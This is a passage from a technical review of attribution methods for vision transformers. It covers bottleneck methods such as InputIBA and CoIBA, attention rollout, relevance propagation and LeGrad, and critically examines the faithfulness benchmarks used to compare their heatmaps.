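In their second analysis, they tested whether the map represents all layers evenly. They ran IBA with whole-token masks at each layer of Swin-B and compared those maps with the maps from each objective, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that is 1 for identical patterns. They conclude that the single term reflects the relevance of each layer more fairly than the sum does. None of the plotted similarities is far above 0.5, so the combined map differs considerably from the single-layer maps with either objective.

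Equal similarity to every layer's map is also a doubtful goal. A map that blurred all the layers' maps together would be about equally similar to each of them. If a network took most of its evidence from a few layers, a faithful map should resemble those layers' maps more than the others. The comparison also uses single-layer IBA maps as the reference for what each layer contributes, and Hong and colleagues criticise those maps for neglecting evidence.

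## Bottlenecks at the input, in training, and methods without a bottleneck

Noise added to the pixels affects every path through a network, but IBA overestimates information most at the input. Zhang and colleagues work around this with InputIBA, which first fits a bottleneck at a deep layer and then searches for the pixels that supply the information kept there.

### Fitting a mask to the pixels

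The first stage is ordinary IBA at a middle layer of VGG-16, with β = 10 and ten steps. It produces a signal Z* in which noise replaces the features that are unnecessary for the prediction.

The second stage looks for a noisy version of the image X that would produce the same signal at that layer:

gX + (1 − g)ε

Here g is a preliminary mask over the pixels, with values between 0 and 1. The fit adjusts g and the mean and spread of the noise ε. When this noisy image passes through the first part of the network, the resulting features should have the same distribution as Z*.

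Neither distribution has a convenient formula, so InputIBA compares them by adversarial training. A small second network, the discriminator, learns to tell samples of Z* from features computed from the noisy image, while InputIBA adjusts g to make the two harder to tell apart. The training uses 200 samples of Z* and lasts 20 epochs (passes through the samples), and InputIBA repeats it for every image. The match can only be approximate, because the noise in Z* is independent from feature to feature, while features computed from any actual input vary together.

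The last stage fits the final damping mask λ in 60 steps with β = 20. The loss again combines cross-entropy with an information penalty, but the stand-in distribution now includes the preliminary mask. If r is the pixel's standardised value, its cost in nats is

ln[(1 − gλ)/(1 − λ)] + [(1 − λ)² + λ²(1 − g)²r²]/[2(1 − gλ)²] − ½

This formula reduces to IBA's penalty at g = 0 and gives zero for every λ at g = 1. For a pixel one standard deviation from its mean, with λ = 0.9, the penalty is 2.21 nats at g = 0, 1.56 at g = 0.5 and 0.39 at g = 0.9. It therefore favors removing pixels to which the second stage gave a low g and hardly affects those with a high g. If the adversarial fit wrongly gives a patch of sky a high g, the penalty does little to remove it in the last stage.

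With this discount, the penalty measures how much more the final mask lets through than the preliminary one would, because InputIBA's stand-in, unlike IBA's, already depends on the image under study. The derivation adds the standard deviations of two noise terms, which is exact only if both use the same random draw. The finished map shows λ itself, so its scores are not in bits.

### Results on VGG-16

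| Method | Localisation ↑ | Insertion ↑ | Deletion ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.476 | 0.710 | 0.045 |
| IBA | 0.356 | 0.713 | 0.090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.283 | 0.703 | 0.133 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.421 | 0.676 | 0.135 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.421 | 0.529 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.155 | 0.358 | 0.210 |

*Results on ImageNet from Zhang and colleagues. Arrows show the better direction.*

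Zhang and colleagues introduced the localisation score, which they call the effective heat ratio. At each threshold in a series, it divides the total score inside the object's bounding box by the number of pixels above the threshold. The final figure is the area under the resulting curve. They computed it on 1,000 images whose boxes cover less than a third of the picture.

InputIBA's lead over IBA on this test is large, but much of it probably comes from resolution. IBA interpolates a 28 by 28 grid, so its bright areas extend past the object's edges, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its lower score to its coarse maps. The score also depends on brightness. In one of their synthetic examples, a map that highlights exactly the right area scores far lower at a quarter of full strength than at full strength.

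The two methods perform about equally on insertion, since the gap between their scores is about as large as the standard errors. InputIBA's deletion score is half of IBA's, which could mean that it finds the decisive pixels more precisely. The lower score could also arise because deleting scattered single pixels leaves black specks all over the object, which may confuse a network more than a solid black area of the same size.

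A retraining test somewhat supports this second reading. Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scored pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell slightly less with InputIBA's scores than with those from Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which produce smooth maps. Smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap. Fine detail therefore improves a map's result in one test and slightly worsens it in another, whether or not the map marks better evidence.

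InputIBA improves on IBA most clearly in a network whose hidden positions don't line up with the input. In the LSTM where IBA gave every word of a review a high score, InputIBA singled out words that expressed an opinion, because its final mask applies to the words themselves.

Each map took 24 seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, the 6,000 images in Hong and colleagues' main tests would take 40 hours, compared with about 6 minutes for CoIBA on ViT-B/16.

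### What a vision transformer would need

The method doesn't require a convolutional network, and a ViT would benefit from it for the same reason the LSTM did. The deep layer only has to show what information is needed for the prediction, because the pixel mask recovers where in the image that information came from. The first bottleneck could therefore sit in a late block, where patch tokens have mixed thoroughly.

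It would have to cover the class token too. Otherwise, nothing would make the second stage preserve pixels whose evidence had already reached that token. The discriminator for VGG-16 uses convolutions, which suit a grid of features. For a ViT, the discriminator would have to take 197 vectors of 768 numbers, so a small transformer would be a natural choice. High-norm tokens could dominate the comparison between the two distributions unless the method standardised the features first.

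The mask could have one value per pixel or one per patch. A per-pixel mask would have to be fitted through the patch embedding, which first merges 256 pixels into one vector. A per-patch mask would have only 196 values and make the adversarial fit easier, but lose the fine detail that gave InputIBA its lead in localisation. The deep layer and β would still have to be chosen, because both determine Z*.

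### Training a transformer with bottlenecks on attention

Like IBA and CoIBA, InputIBA adds noise that the network was not trained with. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* avoids this by training the network with noise from the start.

In each block, each attention head computes an update Δ for each patch token. In a standard ViT, a linear map then adds this update to the token's vector. In the modified network, an encoder first turns Δ into a Gaussian distribution q(z|Δ), the network draws a sample z from it, and a decoder converts z back into an update. The token's own vector continues along the skip connection without noise. The training loss is

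cross-entropy + β Σ D(q(z|Δ)‖p(z))

where p(z) is a standard Gaussian and the sum runs over all heads, blocks and patches. If a head's distribution is the standard Gaussian whatever the image contains, its penalty is zero and its message carries nothing. As in the deep variational information bottleneck, the penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between Δ and z.

The experiments use ViT-Tiny, with 12 blocks of three heads and vectors of 192 numbers, on 100 classes of ImageNet. The network averages its patch tokens at the end instead of using a class token, which would be useless if attention transmitted nothing. When β is very high, each patch in effect contributes to the class prediction independently of the others.

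Even at that extreme, with no attention, a ViT classified 69.2% of the images correctly, compared with 78.2% for an unmodified one. Allowing about one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points, and allowing one nat per patch raised it by about two more. With β = 0, which removes the penalty on information, the modified network came within about one point of the unmodified one, so the encoders and decoders themselves seem to reduce accuracy slightly.

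Attention also made the patches' votes more consistent. Without attention, the votes within one image were often spread over the equivalent of more than 50 classes, and the spread narrowed as β fell.

More heads become active as the penalty weakens, which shows the order in which communication becomes worthwhile. Of the 36 heads, only one was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1, and all of them at β = 0.01. Even the one head active at β = 10 sent little information, with 99% of patches receiving a message of less than 0.5 nats.

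This head, in the last block, responds to repetition. Copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image shifted the head's message to the original patch further with each increase. At β = 10, models from three separate training runs all had a head that appeared to respond this way. But at β = 1, the head whose messages most resembled it was in the seventh block, so the depth at which a network responds to repetition can change with the information budget.

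The method also yields a heatmap for each image, showing how many nats all heads together wrote into each patch token. Bright patches received a lot of context from elsewhere, while the patches that supplied it may be dark, so the heatmap is not an attribution map, though it is easy to mistake for one. If a patch is enough to identify a dog on its own, it needs no context from other patches, and the information it carries through its own skip connection isn't counted, so the most important patch in the image could score zero.

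This approach captures the information flow between patches better than IBA or CoIBA, separately for each head and block, in a network that always runs with this noise. However, it requires training a new network for 1,000 epochs for every β, so the findings describe that network and not an existing classifier that someone needs to explain. The models trained across the range of β give similar class probabilities for most images, but that isn't enough to transfer the findings, since Schaffer and colleagues proved that networks with identical outputs can differ internally.

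### Noise on every component of a trained model

Bottlenecks can be fitted to individual attention heads after a model has been trained. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) does this in GPT-2, a language model, to find a circuit, the smallest set of components that can perform a given task. Each head gets one mask value, λ, which controls how its output is mixed with noise, as in IBA. The method fits all the values together over many examples of the task, and the heads with the highest λ form the circuit. A finer version gives a value to each connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one.

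The loss uses the KL divergence between the original model's output and the noisy model's output, whereas IBA uses cross-entropy with a chosen label. Masks in IBA and CoIBA often lower their loss by correcting the model's mistakes or making the model more confident than it was, but neither change can lower this divergence. The KL term would also work in IBA or CoIBA without other changes to the fit.

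Anyone who reimplements IBCircuit should check its information penalty. When noise replaces every component, the divergence should be zero, but the formula in the paper gives roughly half a nat per component. Bian and colleagues found that a stronger penalty lowered the average λ, as it should, so their code probably uses a different formula.

Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand. In one, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In the other, it has to complete the year a war ended so that it falls after the year the war began. IBCircuit recovered the known heads better than three other methods on the names task, but on the years task it did worse than ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Bian and colleagues suggest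 that the many correct answers to the years task make the fit harder. When they selected connections instead of heads, IBCircuit did better than ACDC on both tasks.

For these comparisons, they replaced the discarded heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences instead of noise, which is a fairer test than reusing the noise from the fit. They also compared noise with a mask that switches heads on or off. On the years task, noise gave better circuits when about 45 or more heads remained, and the mask did better when fewer remained.

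IBCircuit can't produce an attribution map because it identifies model components, not regions of an input. A version for images would need a value for each patch at each head, or 28,224 values (144 × 196) in ViT-B/16, which is fewer than IBA fits at one layer. It could show that a head in block 3 depends on the arm while no later head does, which CoIBA's shared mask can't express. But the competition between redundant copies would probably be worse, because the fit could drop a patch from one head whenever another head carried the same evidence.

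### Attention rollout

The cheapest way to combine layers involves no noise and no fitting. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which follows the attention weights back from the class token to the input patches. In each block, it averages the weights over the heads to get a matrix W and then mixes in the skip connection:

A = ½W + ½I

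where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it is. Multiplying the matrices of all the blocks, with the last block on the left, gives the rollout, and the row for the class token is the map.

A small example is the photograph of a person holding a racket, reduced to a class token and two patches and passed through two transformer blocks. Suppose the attention weights are as follows.

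| Receiving token | From class token | From arm | From racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, class token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Block 1, arm | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Block 1, racket | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Block 2, class token | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

*Attention weights in an invented example.*

In block 2 the class token attends seven times as strongly to the racket as to the arm. But the racket's token took most of its attention from the arm in block 1. After mixing in the skip connection, the class token's row in block 2 is (0.6, 0.05, 0.35). In block 1, the weights on the arm are 0.05 for the class token, 0.9 for the arm itself and 0.35 for the racket. The arm's score is therefore

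0.6 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.20

The same calculation gives the racket 0.24 and leaves 0.56 with the class token. The arm had a seventh of the racket's weight, but rollout gives it about four fifths of the racket's score. Most of the arm's score comes through the racket's token, and a single-layer map taken after block 1 would assign that part to the racket.

The weights of one half are based on the assumption that attention and the skip connection contribute equally to every token in every block, but in ViT-B/16 the balance shifts with depth and differs between class and patch tokens. If attention contributed only a tenth in block 1, with block 2 unchanged, the arm's score would drop to 0.08 and the racket's would rise to 0.33.

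Rollout also ignores the content that the heads transfer. If the matrix that selects this content discarded everything about the arm, the arm would still score 0.20. Rollout leaves out the feed-forward steps too. It also ignores the class, so the photograph gets the same map whether the user asks about "tennis racket" or "person", as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. *GMAR* (2025) addresses one of these weaknesses by using gradients to weight the heads.

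Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout over all six layers and 0.29 for the last layer's attention alone, but the first layer's attention alone reached 0.69. On a model trained to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and no correlation exceeded 0.14.

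Depth creates another difficulty because it can make the rows of the rollout nearly identical. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) applies a classical theorem about products of matrices whose rows sum to one. The theorem uses a contraction coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. The smaller the rollout's coefficient, the more similar its rows are. In the example, block 1 has a coefficient of 0.85. The coefficient of a product can't exceed the product of the coefficients, so 12 such blocks would give the rollout a coefficient of at most about 0.14.

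The class token's map would then look much like the map of any other token. It would show where attention concentrates across the network and little that is specific to the classification. Biccari and colleagues observed this contraction growing with depth in transformers that estimate people's age from metabolic measurements. The theorem also applies to a ViT's rollout, but how far the rows converge depends on the ViT's attention weights. Biccari and colleagues use rollout only as a diagnostic of attention and warn against treating it as a faithful attribution.

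### Relevance propagation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, keep the multiplication over blocks but replace the attention weights with class-specific values. They start with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and pass it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total should stay at 1.

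Skip connections make proportional relevance shares unstable. If a token's value is 1 because the skip path contributed 101 and attention contributed −100, the two paths get relevances of 101 and −100. These add up to 1, but relevances this large can explode over 12 blocks. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two shares by their absolute sizes, here to 0.502 and 0.498. This keeps the totals bounded. It also restores them after matrix multiplications, where the basic rule doesn't preserve them. However, attention ends up with positive relevance even though it lowered the value by 100.

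For each block, they multiply the relevance of every attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with that weight. They set negative products to zero, average over the heads, and add the identity matrix for the skip connection. They multiply these matrices across all blocks to get the map. In the racket example, attention from the racket to the arm would now count only if it raised the score of the chosen class. As with IBA, a patch that counts against the class can't receive a negative score.

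Tests of reduced versions on ViT-B show how much the separate blocks contribute.

| Version | Highest scores first ↓ | Lowest scores first ↑ | Overlap with object ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| All blocks, attention weights instead of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| One block near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |
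| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |

*The first two columns give the area under the accuracy curve as pixels disappear in order of score. From Chefer and colleagues, in percent.*

Using only the last block made all three results slightly worse but still beat rollout over all 12 blocks in two of the three tests. Chefer and colleagues conclude that their method's advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with gradients, so for this method at least, how it scores a layer matters more than how many layers it uses.

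The method runs without any fitting, but *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that it needs access to the model's internals and careful bookkeeping through every component. Layer normalisation is a particular obstacle. Doubling a token's vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the rate of change along the vector itself is zero:

Σⱼ xⱼ ∂LN(x)ᵢ/∂xⱼ = 0

A rule that distributes relevance in proportion to each input times its derivative therefore produces shares that sum to zero, and the relevance disappears at that step.

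Later rules differ mainly in how they handle this step and attention. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two approaches. The first, used by DAVE (2026), treats the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants and sends relevance only through the contents that attention moves. The second, used by AttnLRP (2024), also sends relevance through the calculation of the attention weights, so a patch can get credit for directing attention to another patch. In the racket photograph, only the second approach could credit an arm whose sole effect was to make the class token attend to the racket.

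*Revisiting LRP* (2025) also passes relevance to the vectors that encode each patch's position. AttnLRP doesn't, and its maps tend to highlight a few scattered patches. With the positions included, the maps cover more of the object and do better in tests that remove patches. Some of this relevance reflects a patch's position rather than its content, and a heatmap doesn't separate the two.

*HiLRP* (2026) extends relevance propagation to hierarchical transformers, whose token grid shrinks with depth. It reports that earlier rules either stop at a layer they don't support or lose relevance without warning. Across ten architectures, none of the 14 earlier methods it compared was reliable on every family of vision transformers. CoIBA's noise doesn't need a special rule for each kind of layer, so the method is easier to apply to a new architecture, although a shared mask still has to fit every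 grid size.

### Adding maps instead of multiplying them

Mehri reports that the rollout method ALTI produced maps that were almost entirely zeros on a ViT-B with 8×8-pixel patches, because it multiplies many small numbers, and that it did worse than random scores. ALTI was competitive on a larger model. Another method, GlobEnc, worked on the smaller model but failed on the larger one.

Mehri's alternative is to add. Any attribution method can treat the tokens after some block as its input and explain the rest of the network from there. PLUS does this for every starting layer and sums the maps:

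Σₗ A(fₗ)(xₗ)

where xₗ is the set of tokens entering layer l, fₗ is the network from that layer on, and A is the attribution method. SkipPLUS starts the sum halfway through, so on a network with 12 blocks it adds six maps instead of 12.

The halfway point came from tests that dropped the early layers one at a time. Starting at the first layer and starting in the middle both stood out. The best results came from combining SkipPLUS with DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through all the parts of a block. DecompX produced noisy maps when it started from the early layers, and starting later improved them considerably.

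If the main source of error were that late tokens describe their patches less reliably, dropping the early layers should have made the maps worse. In the models Mehri tested, noise in the early attributions seems to have been the larger problem. The evidence comes from only three classifiers, and bottleneck scores may behave differently because their errors in early layers have another cause.

PLUS applied to IBA would be an unweighted sum of the maps from every layer, which is one way to build the combined map that Hong and colleagues call IBA*. They don't report a version that leaves out the first half of the layers. On ViT-B/16, that version would need six fits, or about 0.36 seconds per image, so it would be a useful low-compute baseline for CoIBA.

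*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) also adds maps, but obtains each from a single gradient. At every layer, it averages the tokens and applies the model's final classifier to get a provisional score for the class. It then measures how fast this score rises with each attention weight in that layer, sets negative values to zero, and averages over heads and receiving tokens. The final map is the average over layers.

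LeGrad is fast, computing 96 maps per second on ViT-B/16, compared with 4 for layer-wise relevance propagation. CoIBA took 0.062 seconds per map, or about 16 maps per second, on different hardware. LeGrad's weak point is its provisional score, because the final classifier was not trained to interpret intermediate tokens. Schaffer and colleagues found that decoded background tokens can match the class better than the object's own tokens, which is a reason to be careful with this score.

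Bousselham and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the average. In a test that removed the lowest-scored regions first, ViT-B/16 did best with fewer layers, while the larger ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved with more. In locating named objects, all three models improved with more layers, up to a point. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that the larger models may gather information over more of their layers. If so, a multi-layer method should help least on ViT-B/16, the model on which Hong and colleagues tested many of CoIBA's settings.

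Training data, as well as model size, affects which layers contribute most to LeGrad's maps. Among three versions of CLIP that shared the ViT-L/14 architecture and differed only in their training data, the last layer contributed most in two and the second to last in the third. In one of the first two, the middle layers also contributed noticeably more than in the other versions. A range of layers that works well for one model may therefore need checking again for another, even one with the same architecture.

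## How the maps score in tests of faithfulness

There is no record of which patches a network relied on, so researchers alter the image in the order given by a map and measure how the classifier's output changes. Hong and colleagues ran several such tests on CoIBA, IBA and five methods that have no bottleneck. Two of the five, Chefer-LRP and Generic, are by Chefer and colleagues and combine attention with relevance or gradients. IIA adds up gradients along paths through the model's internal representations, ViT-CX scores each patch by its effect on the output, and Beyond uses the chain rule to calculate what each token contributes.

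### Insertion and deletion

As in the comparison of layers, deletion blacks out the highest-scored pixels first, and insertion restores them first to a blurred copy of the image. After each step, the test records the probability of the class under study. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the final score as the average of these probabilities:

(1/K) Σₖ p(xₖ)

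where xₖ is the image after step k, and K is the number of steps. Suppose that deletion takes four steps and leaves probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. The score is 12.5%. If the map had put a patch of sky first, the probabilities might have been 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, for a score of 35%.

Both scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. Doubling every value in the map leaves the scores unchanged, so these tests can't show whether the number of bits is right or whether a value of zero guarantees anything.

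Hong and colleagues changed about 3.5% of the pixels at each step and used 6,000 images chosen at random from ImageNet's validation set. They also ran the test on two harder collections, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Model | IBA | Best other baseline | CoIBA |
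|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 17.23 / 59.06 | 15.84 / 60.37 (Beyond) | 13.01 / 62.58 |
| ViT-L/16 | 20.88 / 54.85 | 19.76 / 57.38 (ViT-CX) | 15.40 / 61.14 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 13.95 / 50.18 | 13.69 / 50.51 (IIA) | 11.79 / 53.96 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 21.01 / 65.60 | 19.34 / 64.27 (Beyond) | 17.64 / 67.20 |
| Swin-B | 18.03 / 52.81 | 23.73 / 50.39 (Beyond) | 17.09 / 54.80 |
| Swin2-B | 20.94 / 53.85 | 31.32 / 49.44 (Beyond) | 18.88 / 55.77 |
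| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A | 2.34 / 25.52 | 2.27 / 26.29 (Beyond) | 1.82 / 32.62 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R | 6.56 / 37.85 | 6.79 / 37.58 (Beyond) | 5.14 / 43.56 |

*Deletion (lower is better) / insertion (higher is better), in percent, from Hong and colleagues. The third column gives the method without a bottleneck that has the largest gap between its two scores. The last two rows use a ViT-B trained with stronger regularisation.*

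On ViT-B/16, CoIBA beats IBA by 4.2 points on deletion and 3.5 on insertion, and it beats Beyond by 2.8 points on deletion and 2.2 on insertion. It also scores best on both measures in all 23 combinations of model and dataset that Hong and colleagues list. They give no error bars, but the choice of images can't explain the lead over IBA. Each image's score lies between 0 and 100, so with 6,000 images the standard error of an average is at most 0.65 points.

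CoIBA's lead is smallest on the Swin models. On Swin-B, it is only 0.9 points ahead of IBA on deletion and 2.0 on insertion, while IBA is far ahead of Beyond on deletion. Most of the advantage there seems to come from using a bottleneck at all rather than from using several layers.

Bousselham and colleagues suggested that larger models may gather information over more of their layers, in which case CoIBA should help them more. The results are mixed. Measured by insertion minus deletion, CoIBA's lead over IBA grows from 7.7 points on ViT-B to 11.8 on ViT-L, but falls slightly from 5.3 on DeiT3-B to 5.0 on DeiT3-L.

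On the hard images of ImageNet-A, CoIBA clearly beats IBA, with a combined lead of 7.6 points, but 7.1 of those come from insertion. ViT-B gives the class a low probability to begin with, so deletion can't lower it much. As with the low-confidence images earlier, some of CoIBA's gain may come from improving the model's answer, which doesn't explain why the model was unsure.

### Filling in the missing pixels

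A large black area can itself confuse a classifier. ROAD, which Hong and colleagues also used to compare shared and separate masks, tries to avoid this by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The filled area has no sharp edges, which also makes it harder for the classifier to predict the class from the mask's outline.

The result for each of the two orders of removal is the average of the scores with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels removed, again on 6,000 images.

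| Model | IBA | Best other baseline | CoIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.99 / 68.80 | 17.93 / 68.44 (Beyond) | 16.63 / 73.68 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 15.62 / 61.53 | 14.74 / 61.21 (IIA) | 11.59 / 67.12 |
| ViT-L/16 | 30.55 / 66.97 | 24.30 / 67.27 (ViT-CX) | 22.03 / 74.88 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 19.56 / 71.23 | 19.41 / 70.52 (Beyond) | 15.02 / 76.13 |
| ViT-H, trained with CLIP | 28.30 / 62.29 | 28.11 / 62.96 (Beyond) | 23.38 / 66.95 |

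*ROAD scores with the most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) / the least relevant first (higher is better), from Hong and colleagues.*

CoIBA's lead over IBA is larger in this test than under insertion and deletion. On ViT-B/16, the difference between the two orders of removal is 57.1 points for CoIBA and 47.8 for IBA. Because this test fills in the removed pixels in a third way, the larger lead suggests that CoIBA didn't win the first test only because its maps suited black pixels or blur.

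### Birds with known parts

FunnyBirds is a set of computer-drawn birds in which each class has its own combination of parts, such as beak, wings and tail. The drawing program can produce the same bird without its beak, so testers don't have to cover the beak with a black square. The position of each part is also known, so they can directly compare the map's score for a part with the effect of removing it.

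Completeness covers four checks. In the controlled-data check, the high-scoring parts should include a set known to identify the class. In the preservation check, the prediction should stay the same when only the high-scoring parts are kept. In the deletion check, it should change when those parts are removed. The fourth check, distractibility, measures whether irrelevant parts of the scene get low scores. Correctness measures how well the parts' scores correlate with the change in the class score when each part is removed from the bird. Contrastivity is tested on a single image that combines parts from different classes, and the map for each class should give higher scores to that class's own parts.

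| Measure | IBA | Generic | IIA | CoIBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: controlled data | 96.0 | 91.0 | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| Completeness: preservation | 97.8 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 94.2 |
| Completeness: deletion | 94.4 | 89.6 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Completeness: distractibility | 91.8 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 91.3 |
| Correctness | 76.9 | 74.2 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| Contrastivity | 71.7 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Overall, as published | 80.8 | 87.6 | 84.1 | 89.8 |

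*FunnyBirds scores from Hong and colleagues. Higher is better.*

CoIBA scores 9.0 points higher than IBA overall, but IBA does better on all four completeness checks. The overall score averages completeness, correctness and contrastivity, so CoIBA's 26.5-point lead in contrastivity accounts for 8.8 of the 9.0 points. Even on contrastivity, CoIBA only matches Generic and IIA, which use gradients of the class score.

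The published total for IIA also looks wrong. The other six methods' totals match a formula in which distractibility makes up half of completeness, and the same formula gives IIA 88.2 instead of 84.1. If 88.2 is correct, CoIBA leads the best method without a bottleneck by 1.6 points.

The improvement in telling classes apart is real and useful. Khakzar and colleagues had already found that IBA assigns relevance to patches that don't support the class, and CoIBA seems to do this much less on FunnyBirds. But it isn't clear that the extra layers are responsible. IBA used the sixth layer, where tokens may not yet contain much evidence distinguishing the classes, so moving its single bottleneck later might have helped too. Masking whole tokens instead of single features may also have contributed. Hong and colleagues don't report FunnyBirds scores for IBA with either change.

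### Locating objects

The localisation test uses the effective heat ratio, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with InputIBA. Maps score higher when their brightest areas lie inside the box that people drew around the object.

| Model | IBA | Best other baseline | CoIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.297 | 0.277 (Chefer-LRP) | 0.248 |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned to focus on the object | 0.310 | 0.297 (Chefer-LRP) | 0.253 |
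| DeiT-B | 0.235 | 0.252 (Chefer-LRP) | 0.269 |
| ViT-L | 0.213 | 0.236 (Chefer-LRP) | 0.247 |
| DeiT3-L | 0.245 | 0.304 (IIA) | 0.334 |
| ViT-B, trained with CLIP | 0.258 | 0.247 (Generic) | 0.305 |

*Effective heat ratio, from Hong and colleagues. Higher is better.*

CoIBA does best on ten of the twelve models tested. The exceptions are the standard ViT-B and its fine-tuned version, where IBA ranks first of seven methods and CoIBA ranks fifth and sixth, respectively. The result on the standard ViT-B conflicts with the pixel-removal tests, in which CoIBA clearly beats IBA on that model.

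ViT-B may use more of the background than the other models do, and CoIBA's maps may reflect this. The fine-tuned version offers a test, because training a network to rely more on the object should move a faithful map towards the object. IBA's score rose by 0.013 and CoIBA's by 0.005, but these changes are too small to show which method is more faithful.

Bounding boxes are also a crude standard. *Does Explainability Transfer* found that methods in the Grad-CAM family scored highest with boxes on most models, but that much of their lead came from saturation of the measure. Their maps didn't locate objects accurately when compared with pixel-level outlines.

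### Randomising the weights

Schulz and colleagues checked that IBA's maps change when random numbers replace a convolutional network's weights. Hong and colleagues repeated this test for CoIBA on ViT-B/16 with 1,000 images. They randomised single attention layers in one version and ever larger parts of the network in another, then measured the structural similarity between the old and new maps. CoIBA's maps changed, and by similar amounts whichever attention layer they randomised.

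The paper concludes that the maps are faithful, but a map that responds to the weights may still be wrong. The random noise makes even repeated runs differ slightly, so the similarity between two runs on the unchanged network would have been a useful reference. The plots omit IBA, so they don't show whether using several layers makes the maps more or less sensitive to the weights.

Another test in the same supplement, sensitivity-N, masks random sets of pixels and correlates the map's total score inside each set with the fall in confidence. CoIBA has the highest correlations for sets of more than about 1,000 pixels, but correlations are only about 0.05 or less for every method. A map that ranks pixels well can evidently be almost useless for predicting the effect of removing a random set.

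### How well did IBA have to play?

In the main comparisons, Hong and colleagues placed IBA's bottleneck at the sixth layer and set β to 10. This value worked for Schulz and colleagues on convolutional networks, but nothing suggests it is the best value for a vision transformer. For CoIBA, Hong and colleagues searched over the range of layers, β, the number of steps, the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser. CoIBA's lead on ViT-B/16 also depends on placing the noise before attention.

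The sixth layer is halfway through ViT-B but only a quarter of the way through ViT-L, which has 24 blocks. CoIBA used layers 4–12 in ViT-B and 8–24 in ViT-L. If IBA stayed at the sixth layer in the large models, as the description implies, that could explain part of its poor result on ViT-L, where CoIBA's lead is widest.

A poor choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain CoIBA's advantage over single-layer IBA. CoIBA also beat IBA*, which combines separate IBA maps from several layers, by a large margin. But IBA* still masks single features rather than whole tokens. Isolating the effect of using several layers would require a single-layer baseline with a whole-token mask, noise added before attention, and a layer and β chosen on separate images.

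CoIBA's layer range was chosen by insertion and deletion scores, but that choice can't explain its lead of nearly eight points. On images that ViT-B classifies confidently, ranges that start at layer 2, 4 or 6 and end at layer 12 score within about two points of one another. IBA's untuned settings seem the more serious problem.

### Images unlike any photograph

All the tests that remove pixels give the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. The class probability may therefore fall because the map correctly marked the evidence or because the altered image is unusual.

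The choice of fill can even reverse the correct ranking of pixels. Take a linear model whose score is a − b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.7. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the score to −0.2, and blacking out the second raises it to 0.9. With a white fill, removing the first pixel raises the score to 0.8, and removing the second lowers it to −0.1. The map that does best in the deletion test therefore ranks the first pixel highest when the fill is black and the second pixel highest when it is white.

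Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that for linear models, the best pixel ranking for a deletion test depends on how the test alters the deleted pixels. If it fills them with black, the best ranking orders pixels by gradient times pixel value. If it adds uniform noise, the best ranking uses the gradient alone. They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with 11 fills, and found that the methods' ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the fill. They saw the same instability on a vision transformer.

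The insertion ranking was much more stable, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's feature space. Insertion starts from a fully degraded image, so it favours maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, comes from images that still look fairly normal. Picard and colleagues also found that, among commonly used fills, those that removed more information produced stranger images.

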